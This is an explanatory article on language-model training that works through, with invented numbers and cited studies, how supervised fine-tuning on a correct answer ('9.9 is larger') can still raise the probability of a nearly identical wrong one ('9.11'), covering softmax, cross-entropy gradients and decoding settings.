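# Why supervised fine-tuning on good answers can leave a nearly identical bad answer likely

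## How a language model scores an answer and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way, one piece at a time. Developers first train the network to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The simplest form of this further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect good answers to a set of prompts and train the model to assign those answers a higher probability.

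SFT trains only on good answers, which becomes a problem when a bad answer is nearly identical to a good one. The model computes an answer's probability one token at a time, and the two answers share nearly all their tokens. Whether SFT makes the bad answer less or more likely depends on how the token probabilities combine.

### Tokens and the running example

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Each token comes from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. Tokenizers differ in where they cut. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, give the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer keeps whole and another splits into "dog" and "s". They also trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, and the models' results on standard tests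 differed noticeably.

Tokenizers split numbers in very different ways. Altıntaş and colleagues note that GPT-4's tokenizer breaks a run of digits into groups of three, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7". Llama 3 has one token each for 10, 99 and 100, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), whereas Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit. Claude's tokenizer is not public, but Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, inferred that it groups digits in threes from the token counts that Anthropic's interface returns.

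The running example is the prompt "Which number is larger, 9.9 or 9.11?", which became well known because chatbots got it wrong. The reference answer, the good answer that SFT trains on, is "The larger number is 9.9". The flawed answer is "The larger number is 9.11". Suppose the tokenizer gives each word its own token, separates the decimal point from the digits and keeps "11" whole. Both answers then have seven tokens and differ only in the last, which is "9" in the reference answer and "11" in the flawed one.

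The six shared tokens are the prefix, and the seventh position is the diverging position. Two answers that share a long prefix and differ in one or a few tokens are a near-identical pair. A tokenizer that splits every digit would turn "11" into "1" and "1", giving the flawed answer an eighth token, but the two answers would still first differ at the seventh position.

### From logits to the probability of an answer

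At each position the network computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and can be any real number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

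This function gives every token a probability above zero, however low its logit. The probabilities add up to one, so one token's probability can rise only if the combined probability of the others falls by the same amount. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all four scores in the toy example would leave them unchanged. The gap of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" about 1.35 times as probable as "the" (e to the power 0.3), whatever the other two words score.

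To write an answer, the system picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each probability is therefore conditional on everything before it. The chain rule of probability, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, apply to word sequences, makes the probability of the whole answer a product:

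π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_<T)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, T is the number of tokens in the answer, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is all the answer's tokens before position t. π denotes the probabilities the model assigns. The product is the answer's sequence probability.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a model gives the tokens of the running example these probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens above it:

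| Position | Token | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| 2 | larger | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 3 | number | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 4 | is | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 6 | . | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 7, reference answer | 9 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| 7, flawed answer | 11 | 0.55 | −0.60 |

The first six probabilities, which both answers share, multiply to about 0.305. The reference answer has a sequence probability of 0.305 × 0.40, or about 0.12, and the flawed answer has one of 0.305 × 0.55, or about 0.17. The remaining probability, roughly 0.71, is spread over everything else the model could write, including correct answers worded differently, such as "9.9 is larger".

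The last column gives logarithms because multiplying many probabilities quickly produces very small numbers. If each token of a 2,000-token answer had a probability of one half, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10^−602, far below the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The log-probability of the reference answer is the sum of its seven entries, about −2.10, and that of the flawed answer is about −1.79. The log-probability of an answer is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer.

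The example leaves out the end-of-answer token, which a real model must produce in order to stop. Jurafsky and Martin point out that without an end symbol, the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to one, instead of the probabilities of all sequences of every length. So 0.12 is the probability that an answer begins with those seven tokens, and it includes longer answers such as "The larger number is 9.9, because…" This seems to matter little here. The sentence is complete after either number, so the model should be about equally likely to stop after each.

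### What supervised fine-tuning trains

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning, keeps the next-token objective of the original training but changes the data. Jurafsky and Martin explain that it is called "supervised" because each instruction or question in the data comes with a correct answer. The datasets often have only thousands of examples, and SFT takes a small fraction of the compute used for the original training.

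A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one prompt and its reference answer, the SFT loss is

L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

with the sum running over the tokens of the answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the same formula, averaged over a dataset. By the chain rule, L is just the log-probability of the reference answer with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss and raising the sequence probability of the reference answer are the same thing.

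The formula is a case of cross-entropy loss, which compares two probability distributions over the vocabulary. In SFT the target distribution gives probability one to the correct token and zero to every other token, so the terms for the other tokens are zero and the loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token. With the invented numbers above, the loss on the reference answer is about 2.10. The six shared tokens contribute 1.19 and the final "9" contributes 0.92 (the sum is slightly off because of rounding).

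Many implementations average the loss over the tokens instead of summing it, which for a single answer changes the size of a training step but not its direction. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss and use them only as context, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes.

Training uses gradient descent. A program computes how a small change in each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for many prompts and answers.

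At every position, training supplies the correct earlier tokens as input, regardless of what the model would have written. This is usually called teacher forcing (Jurafsky and Martin). For example, a model at the start of SFT might be inclined to open with "Both numbers are close". At position seven, its input is still the prompt followed by "The larger number is 9.", the target is the token "9", and the loss is −log π("9") given that input.

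If we trained the same model on the flawed answer instead, the inputs and targets at the first six positions would be the same as for the reference answer, and so would six of the seven terms in the loss. Training on the reference answer therefore also trains the model to produce all but the last token of the flawed one. The two losses differ only at the last position, where the loss on the reference answer has a term for "9" and none for "11". The probability of the flawed answer is the probability of the shared prefix, which training raises, times the probability of "11" after that prefix, which competes with "9". The definitions alone don't determine whether the flawed answer becomes more or less likely.

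Some evidence suggests that SFT can separate right answers from wrong ones only weakly, even when they don't share a long prefix. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) fine-tuned a base model, Mistral-7B, on 6,615 multiple-choice questions, each paired with its correct answer. The average likelihood of the correct answers appeared to rise during training, but the most likely wrong answers did not fall sharply behind, and accuracy improved only modestly. The options were phrases such as "a fruit" and "a leaf", which have little in common beyond the article, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a shared prefix. But it weakens the assumption that making good answers more likely is enough to make bad ones less likely.

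### Preference pairs and the order of training

An SFT example contains no wrong answer, whereas a preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt is "What is malaria?", the chosen answer quotes a health agency's definition, and the rejected answer is "I don't know what malaria is". The label is a relative judgement, so the chosen answer need not be perfect, and the annotator need not be able to write a better one. For the running example, the natural pair has "The larger number is 9.9" as chosen and "The larger number is 9.11" as rejected.

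Preference-based training can use such pairs in two ways. The older method trains a second network, a reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and applies a loss directly to the probabilities of the two answers.

In the usual account, this training comes last. Jurafsky and Martin list pretraining on large text corpora, then SFT, then preference alignment. *Value Drifts* (2025) also describes preference optimization after SFT as common practice, done for training stability and better overall performance. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained their "Think" models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and saw gains at each stage. A verifiable reward comes from a program,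 such as a unit test or an exact-match check, rather than from a human or learned judge. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and verifiable rewards teach judgement.

Recent recipes depart from this order fairly often, though most still put SFT first. Of the open models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 had SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, while Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a final alignment stage after it. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning after SFT, almost entirely on verifiable reasoning tasks, with preference rewards kept for a short last phase on chat and style. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using SFT followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, described as the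 standard paradigm, with no separate DPO stage in the outline. In on-policy distillation, the model learns from a teacher model's probabilities on text the model itself has generated. Ettinger and colleagues skipped SFT for one Olmo 3 variant, RL-Zero, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

A developer can use the decimal question for SFT by writing out the correct answer, or for DPO by pairing the correct answer with the wrong one. The question also works for reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, because a program can check which of two decimals is larger, so nobody has to write a rejected answer in advance.

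## Three things "the bad answer stays likely" can mean

A claim that a bad answer stays likely after SFT can refer to any of three quantities, and a single training run can move them in different directions. The first is the sequence probability of the bad answer, which is the chance that the model, sampling freely, writes "The larger number is 9.11" word for word. The second is the probability of the wrong token, which is the chance that, after writing "The larger number is 9.", the model writes "11" next. The third is the ranking, meaning which of the two answers has the higher sequence probability.

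The margin is the log-probability of the reference answer minus that of the flawed one, so it is positive when the model ranks the reference answer higher. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) explains that a margin of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, and a margin of log 2 (about 0.69) means the reference answer is twice as probable.

### Separating the prefix from the last token

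Grouping the six shared factors in the chain-rule product for each answer gives

P(flawed) = P(prefix) × P(wrong | prefix)

P(reference) = P(prefix) × P(right | prefix)

Here "wrong" stands for the token "11", "right" stands for the final "9", and every probability is also conditional on the prompt. Both equations are exact. Taking logarithms of the first one, before and after training, and subtracting gives

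Δlog P(flawed) = Δlog P(prefix) + Δlog P(wrong | prefix)

where Δ means the value after training minus the value before. SFT on the reference answer should make the prefix term positive and will usually make the wrong-token term negative, since "11" competes with "9". The flawed answer rises or falls depending on which term is larger.

The prefix has no effect on the margin. It contributes the same amount to both log-probabilities, so it cancels:

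margin = log P(right | prefix) − log P(wrong | prefix)

The softmax denominator cancels as well, which leaves the difference between the logits of "9" and "11". The margin alone therefore doesn't determine how often the model writes either answer. Sequence probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15 give the same margin as 0.000030 and 0.000015.

This is the simplest kind of pair, in which both answers end at the diverging position. If more text follows, each answer's probability is also multiplied by the probability of its remaining tokens given everything before them. With a tokenizer that splits every digit, the flawed answer's probability would include such a factor for its second "1".

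Researchers often reduce the ranking to a yes-or-no score. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define ranking accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the other one. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred answers alone, and ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. A known weakness of this measure is that it can make a model look worse at ranking than it is, because preferred answers tend to be longer and each extra token usually lowers an answer's probability. Near-identical pairs of equal length avoid this problem.

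### When the flawed answer rises and when it falls

Suppose that before SFT the model rarely opens its answer with "The larger number is" and might instead open with "9.11 is bigger" or "Let's compare the decimals". The whole prefix has a probability of 0.001, and after that prefix "9" has a probability of 0.3 and "11" has 0.6. After SFT on many answers in the reference style, the prefix has a probability of 0.5, and after it "9" has 0.6 and "11" has 0.35. The table compares this case with one in which the prefix was already likely and the probabilities for the last token change in the same way. All the numbers are invented.

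| | Unlikely prefix: before | Unlikely prefix: after | Likely prefix: before | Likely prefix: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "9" after the prefix | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "11" after the prefix | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Reference answer | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Flawed answer | 0.0006 | 0.175 | 0.48 | 0.315 |
| Margin | −0.69 | 0.54 | −0.69 | 0.54 |

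With the unlikely prefix, SFT makes the flawed answer about 290 times as probable, raising it from 0.0006 to 0.175. It does this even though it teaches the model to prefer the right number. The wrong token's own probability falls from 0.6 to 0.35, and the reference answer now ranks above the flawed one. The flawed answer's log-probability still rises by 5.68, because the prefix contributes +6.21 and the wrong token only −0.54.

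With the likely prefix, the flawed answer falls from 0.48 to 0.315. The wrong token contributes −0.54 as before, but the prefix can add only 0.12 because it was already likely. The margin is the same in both cases, so someone tracking only the margin during training could not tell them apart.

The break-even condition follows from the product. The flawed answer becomes more probable when the prefix grows by a larger factor than the one by which the wrong token shrinks:

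P_after(prefix) / P_before(prefix) > P_before(wrong | prefix) / P_after(wrong | prefix)

or, in logarithms, Δlog P(prefix) > −Δlog P(wrong | prefix). When the two sides are equal, the flawed answer stays where it was. In both cases above the right-hand side is 0.6 / 0.35, or about 1.71, so the prefix has to become at least 71% more probable for the flawed answer to gain. A prefix that starts above 0.58 can't do this, since no probability can exceed one. For a prefix that grows 500-fold, as in the unlikely case, the wrong token would have to drop from 0.6 to below 0.0012 to keep the flawed answer from rising. SFT could in principle do that, but it would need to make the model almost certain about the last token.

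A large rise in the flawed answer's probability is most plausible early in SFT, when the model is still learning the style of the reference answers. Once the model has learned that style, further training can add little probability to the shared prefix, so whether the flawed answer becomes more or less likely depends on the last token.

### Long prefixes

The unlikely case requires a large increase in probability over a short prefix. For the joint probability of six tokens to rise from 0.001 to 0.5, the geometric mean of their individual probabilities has to rise from about 0.32 to about 0.89. Much of that increase could come at one or two positions, because a model that has already written "The larger" will probably assign high probability to "number is".

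A long prefix needs far less change per token. For realistic figures, *InfoSFT* (2026) measured the probabilities that several small open models gave to the tokens of their own answers, using 100 questions from a mathematics dataset and 100 from a coding dataset. The averages ran from 90.5% to 93.6%. Suppose, then, that SFT raises every token of a shared prefix from 0.93 to 0.95, while the wrong token at the end falls from 0.6 to 0.35 as before. Each prefix token becomes only about 2% more probable, but the gains multiply:

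| Tokens in the prefix | Prefix multiplies by | Flawed answer multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.14 | 0.66 |
| 26 | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 500 | about 42,000 | about 24,000 |

A prefix of 26 tokens, roughly one sentence, is already long enough to make up for the wrong token's loss. This suggests that a worked solution with an error in its last line is more prone to the effect than a one-line answer.

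Using 0.93 for every token is a simplification. In real text, many tokens have probabilities near 1 and a few have much lower ones, and for a given average this spread makes the product smaller. The models in *InfoSFT* were also scoring their own answers. A reference answer written by a person or another model probably contains more tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so the probability of its prefix could rise more.

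An answer's probability can also rise by a large factor and still be small. In the 100-token example, the flawed answer's probability rises fivefold, from about 0.0004 to about 0.002, so the model would still write that exact text only about once in 500 tries.

Length also affects how the margin looks on a chart. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reports that the log-probabilities of rejected answers rose along with those of chosen ones during SFT. It defines an answer's log-probability as the average over its tokens. On that scale, a margin of 0.69 between two 100-token answers becomes only 0.007. The two curves would nearly overlap, even though the model would write one answer twice as often as the other.

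### What a user sees

The 290-fold rise is a poor measure of harm for a user who asks which number is larger, because that user wants the right number and doesn't much care how the answer is worded. Before SFT, the model in the unlikely case put 99.9% of its probability on answers that open differently, and many of those may have named 9.11 too. If, across all wordings, it named the wrong number 60% of the time before training and 35% afterwards, its error rate would have fallen even though one wrong sentence had become 290 times as common. If instead the earlier model mostly rambled without naming a number, SFT would have replaced unhelpful answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones, and users would see the wrong number more often. The sequence probability of one flawed answer isn't enough to distinguish these cases. We would need the total probability of a wrong number over all wordings,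 found by multiplying the probability of each prefix by the chance of a wrong number after it and adding the results.

Some evidence suggests that comparing whole-answer probabilities is a weak way to find the right answer to a given question. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, drew 32 answers to each question in six benchmarks and checked whether the more probable answers were more often correct. For answers to the same question, the correlations scattered evenly around zero, and only a mathematics benchmark, MATH500, had a positive average. But across different questions, a more probable answer was often more likely to be right. The sampled answers could differ in wording and length, which may account for part of the noise. The answers in a near-identical pair have the same wording apart from the number, so the margin between them almost entirely reflects the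 choice of number.

Once the model has written the prefix, the outcome depends on the decoding method, the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in both cases above it would write "11" before SFT and "9" afterwards, whether "11" had kept a probability of 0.35 or of 0.01. If a third token outranked both, a positive margin would not be enough to produce the right answer. Greedy decoding always reaches this position when the prefix has a probability above one half, because every token in the prefix must then have more than half the probability at its own position. With a prefix at 0.001, it may well open with other words and never reach this position.

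Greedy decoding and the margin rank the two answers the same way when both end at the diverging position, but they can rank them differently when an answer continues. Suppose the tokenizer splits every digit and the model, after the prefix, gives "1" a probability of 0.5 and "9" a probability of 0.4. After "1", it gives a second "1" a probability of 0.6, because it might also stop at 9.1. The probability of the rest of the flawed answer after the prefix is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, compared with 0.40 for the reference answer if the model always stops after "9". The margin favours the reference answer, but greedy decoding produces the flawed one because "1" is the most likely token at both steps. Zenn and Geiping make the general point that favouring the most likely next token is different from maximising the probability of the whole answer.

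If the system instead draws tokens at random (sampling), the model in both cases still writes "11" after SFT in 35% of the answers that reach the diverging position. A setting called temperature (T) changes the odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The share of "11" stays at 35% at T = 1, but drops to about 25% at T = 0.5 and about 10% at T = 0.25. According to Google's *Content generation parameters*, the system always selects the most probable token at T = 0, although a small amount of variation remains possible.

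Another common setting, top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.95, it keeps both "9" and "11", whose probabilities of 0.6 and 0.35 add up to 0.95, and the rescaling raises "11" to about 37%. Top-p protects against improbable tokens, so it doesn't help when the wrong token is the second most probable.

Developers who build on commercial models can no longer always choose between these methods. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page lists defaults of 1.0 for temperature and 0.95 for top-p, and states that the model, released in July 2026, ignores custom values for both. For the next model, Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove these parameters from their code. Requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set them can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Google's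 *Gemini 3 prompting guide* had already advised against low temperatures, warning of looping and degraded performance. On a model with those Gemini defaults, the wrong token's probability matters even when the ranking is correct. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 both reason before answering by default, and after sound reasoning the odds at the last token may be far more lopsided than 0.6 to 0.35.

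Test scores can hide the difference. A model that gets this question wrong in more than a third of its samples would still get full marks on it in a benchmark run with greedy decoding. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that greedy decoding beat sampling on most of the benchmarks it covered. The exception was AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions.

Majority voting, which draws many answers and returns the most common final result, recovers much of what sampling loses. If every sample had the odds of the example after SFT, a vote over 32 samples would return 9.9 about nine times in ten. With the odds from before SFT, it would return 9.11 nearly every time, so voting helps only if the right number is already the most likely. Unlike greedy decoding, voting counts answers with the same number together, even when their wording differs. On a set of school mathematics problems,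 Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, measured 55.6% accuracy for a Llama 2 chat model with greedy decoding and 70.7% with a vote over 32 samples, without further training.

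## What the cross-entropy loss does to the wrong token

The break-even condition depends on how far SFT lowers the probability of "11" after the shared prefix. The cross-entropy loss does lower it, so the common claim that nothing in the loss does, because cross-entropy has no penalty for wrong answers, is literally false. Much of that claim still holds in weaker forms.

### The claim and the normalisation objection

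Hong and colleagues argue in the ORPO paper that every token except the reference token has a target of zero and so drops out of the loss. They conclude that cross-entropy gives "no direct penalty or compensation for the logits of non-answer tokens", and use this to explain why rejected answers became more probable in their SFT run.

When the correct token is "9", the cross-entropy loss includes only the probability of "9", but it still depends on the logit of the wrong token, "11". Softmax computes the probability of "9" by dividing by a sum over all the logits, including the logit of "11". Lowering the logit of "11" therefore raises the probability of "9" and reduces the loss.

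Hong and colleagues cite *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017), a computer-vision paper, for the missing penalty. That paper describes nearly the opposite problem, in which easily classified negatives make up most of the cross-entropy loss and dominate the gradient. But those negatives are whole training examples, mostly patches of background, and each has its own loss term. The token "11" is one option within a single example, so the citation doesn't settle whether the penalty is missing.

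*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accommodates both sides by rewriting cross-entropy as reinforcement learning in which the model samples one token and receives a reward. The reward is 1/p for the reference token, where p is its probability, and 0 for any other token. Sampling "11" therefore carries no penalty, but the reward for "9" raises the probability of "9" and takes probability away from the other tokens. Whether that counts as a "direct" penalty is partly a question of wording, but the gradient gives the exact size of the effect.

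### The gradient

Substituting the softmax formula into −log p for the target (the reference token) gives

L = −z_target + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Now differentiate with respect to the logit z_v of any token v. The first term contributes −1 if v is the target and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(z_v) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the token's probability, p_v. So

∂L/∂z_v = p_v − 1[v is the target]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. This is a standard textbook result, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* summarises it as prediction minus observation.

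Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative, so the target's logit rises by the step size times (1 − p_target), and every other logit falls by the step size times its token's probability. The logit of a wrong token with a probability of 0.6 falls six times as much as that of a wrong token with a probability of 0.1.

Take the model from the earlier examples after the prefix "The larger number is 9.", with 0.3 on "9", 0.6 on "11" and 0.1 on one other token. Suppose that the logits are free, meaning that training can change each one independently. One step of size 1 has this effect:

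| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Before rescaling | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9" (right) | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0.604 | 0.59 |
| "11" (wrong) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.329 | 0.32 |
| Other | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.090 | 0.09 |

The fourth column is each probability multiplied by e to the power of its logit change, and the last column is the fourth divided by its total, 1.024. After a single step, the probability of "11" has fallen by almost half and is now lower than that of "9".

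Researchers have long known about this push. In *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Senécal and Bengio (2003) split the same gradient into positive reinforcement for the observed word and negative reinforcement for every word, weighted by its probability. The negative part took the most computation because it had to be calculated for every word in the vocabulary. They estimated it from a sample of words, which made training about 100 times faster.

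A training step has to lower the total probability of the competing tokens, but not the probability of each one, so Wu and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they write that the probabilities of competing tokens are forced to decrease. Suppose instead that "9", the correct token, and "11" each have a probability of 0.05 and a third token has 0.9. After one step of size 1, the third token drops to 0.67, "9" rises to 0.24, and "11" also rises, to 0.09. The logit of "11" fell, but the third token's logit fell much further. When "11" is the most probable wrong token, as in the decimal example, it is sure to lose probability because no other logit falls as far.

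### A push that singles out no error

How strongly training pushes a token down depends on the token's probability, not on whether the token is wrong. Suppose that at the second position of the reference answer the model gives "larger" a probability of 0.5 and "bigger" 0.4. Training on "larger" then pushes "bigger" down with a strength of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for "11" at the end, even though "The bigger number is 9.9" would also be a good answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* with the sentence "I like coffee", which also trains the model away from "tea".

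Some researchers therefore argue that cross-entropy suppresses alternatives too much, the opposite of Hong and colleagues' complaint. In *LP-SFT*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on data from several domains. With plain cross-entropy, its single-try accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 69.5% to 51.6%. When they added a term that preserves the original proportions among the model's most likely alternatives to the reference token, accuracy after training was 64.2%. This is decent evidence that cross-entropy pushes down non-target tokens hard enough to do damage. It is also compatible with a weaker version of the ORPO claim, that SFT applies no *extra* force to errors.

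A loss that pushes down less on non-reference tokens can keep errors likely along with good alternatives. The simplest version of the method that Li, Chen and colleagues propose takes probability only from the most likely non-reference token. It stops once the reference token is the most likely, because they reason that greedy decoding then gives the right output. In the decimal example, it would stop after one step and leave "11" at about 0.34, so sampling would still often produce the error.

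An explicit penalty doesn't necessarily target plausible errors either. In one of their pretraining variants, Wu and colleagues gave a negative reward to every wrong token outside the model's top 100. In a later stage of training, this variant matched or slightly beat ordinary cross-entropy. A likely wrong token such as "11" would be well inside the top 100, so the penalty would not apply to it.

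### A push that fades

The target's logit rises by 1 − p_target, and the other tokens' logits fall by the same total amount. Both changes shrink towards zero as the target's probability approaches 1. In the worked example, the target's logit rises by 0.70 in the first step and 0.41 in the second. After ten steps, the probability of "9" is 0.94 and that of "11" is 0.04, and the next step raises the target's logit by only 0.06. After a hundred steps, the probability of "11" is about 0.004. From there, each tenfold reduction takes roughly ten times as many steps.

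Fading can help SFT because it shifts the training signal to the tokens the model finds unlikely. With the seven invented token probabilities from the start, the target logits would rise by 0.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.60. The final "9" accounts for 38% of the total. In a 500-token solution with an average token probability of 0.93, one decisive token with probability 0.3 would account for about 2%.

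Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, measured the average probability that models gave to the reference tokens before SFT. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, about 0.50 on medical reasoning, and about 0.01 on puzzles made of text-art lettering. So the average push is already fairly weak on familiar material when SFT begins.

They also found that cross-entropy can put too much weight on unlikely tokens. Excluding reference tokens with a probability below 0.2 from the loss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 22.7 to 38.2. Presumably many of those tokens were just wording the model would not have chosen. But the same rule would exclude the final "9" whenever the model gave it a probability below 0.2, which is when the model most needs correcting.

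### Contexts and data

Each gradient applies to one context, which consists of the prompt and the reference tokens so far. With free logits, training on the reference answer lowers the probability of "11" after "The larger number is 9." and in no other context. A model that opens with "The bigger number is" reaches a context that training has not changed. Training also doesn't change the probabilities of tokens after the first error. If the tokenizer splits every digit, SFT lowers the probability of the first "1" after the decimal point but not of the second, because "The larger number is 9.1" never occurs as a training context.

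The ORPO claim comes closest to being right when the chosen and rejected answers diverge within the first few words, as they often do in ordinary preference data. After that point, SFT doesn't train on any of the rejected answer's contexts, so the loss doesn't directly change the probabilities of its remaining tokens. If those tokens still become more probable, as they apparently did in ORPO's experiment, the cause must be the parameters that different contexts share, since a missing penalty can explain only why nothing stopped the increase.

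The data may also contain the error. The derivative for token v in a given context, averaged over a dataset, is p_v minus the frequency with which v follows that context. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, write the gradient in this form. Suppose that 5% of the answers to the decimal question in the SFT data say 9.11, all in the same wording. The derivative for "11" is then zero when its probability is 0.05, and training raises that probability if it falls to 0.01. A model that reproduces the 5% error rate therefore has a lower average loss at this position (about 0.20) than a more accurate model that errs only 1% of the time (about 0.24).

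This exact matching requires right and wrong answers to follow the same context, or contexts that the model can't tell apart. If every question occurs only once, a large model can memorise each answer instead, including the wrong ones. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out that reference tokens in real SFT data are often noisy or only one of several valid choices. They replace the all-or-nothing target with a softer distribution Q, which makes the derivative p_v − Q_v. This helps with "11" only if Q gives "11" a low probability.

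### The limiting case

Now suppose that the model has separate, free logits for every context, that the data contain one answer to the prompt, and that training runs to convergence. The probability of every reference token then approaches 1 in its own context. The probability of the prefix therefore approaches 1, and the probability of "11" after it approaches 0. The flawed answer's probability is the product of the two, so it also approaches 0. Under these assumptions, SFT does eliminate the flawed answer, even though that answer never appears in the training data.

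It does so only in the limit. Dive into Deep Learning notes that when a model can get every training example right, the loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the parameters and keeps falling as the logits grow. The flawed answer can also rise a long way first. Give each of the six prefix positions its own logits, with 0.316 on the reference token and the rest on one alternative, so that the whole prefix starts at 0.001. Start the last position at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 as before, and take steps of size 1 everywhere:

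| Steps | Prefix | "9" after the prefix | "11" after the prefix | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 600 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

The flawed answer becomes about 85 times as probable within three steps, and its probability takes about 600 steps to return to its starting value. These step counts depend on the step size and don't translate into passes over a real dataset. But the rise doesn't require shared parameters or errors in the data, since it occurs here without either.

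Real fine-tuning breaks all of the assumptions:

- A real network computes the logits for every context from the same weights, so training in one context changes the probabilities in others.
- Developers stop long before convergence. Hong and colleagues, for instance, ran SFT for a single pass over the data before applying DPO.
- SFT datasets contain several wordings of the same answer and some wrong answers.
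- Users ask questions that are not in the data. A model with separate logits for every context would learn nothing about 8.8 and 8.11 from an example about 9.9 and 9.11, so a useful model has to break the first assumption.

The output layer alone restricts how the logits can change. It computes them by multiplying the hidden state h, a list of D numbers, by a matrix W with one row per token. D is usually much smaller than the vocabulary (4,096 against 49,152 in the largest setting that Godey and Artzi trained). They show that training therefore can't move the logits of many contexts exactly along the gradient. They also measured a 95–99% drop in the gradient's size as it passes back through this layer to the rest of the network, which they argue slows training considerably.

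Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts the measurement but disputes that the bottleneck is harmful, because the part of the gradient that doesn't get through the output layer still trains that layer. In a small model, removing that part from the output layer's update raised the validation loss from 2.26 to 2.89. Murugan's models had at most about 2 million parameters, compared with 2 billion for Godey and Artzi, so whether the bottleneck harms larger models remains an open question.

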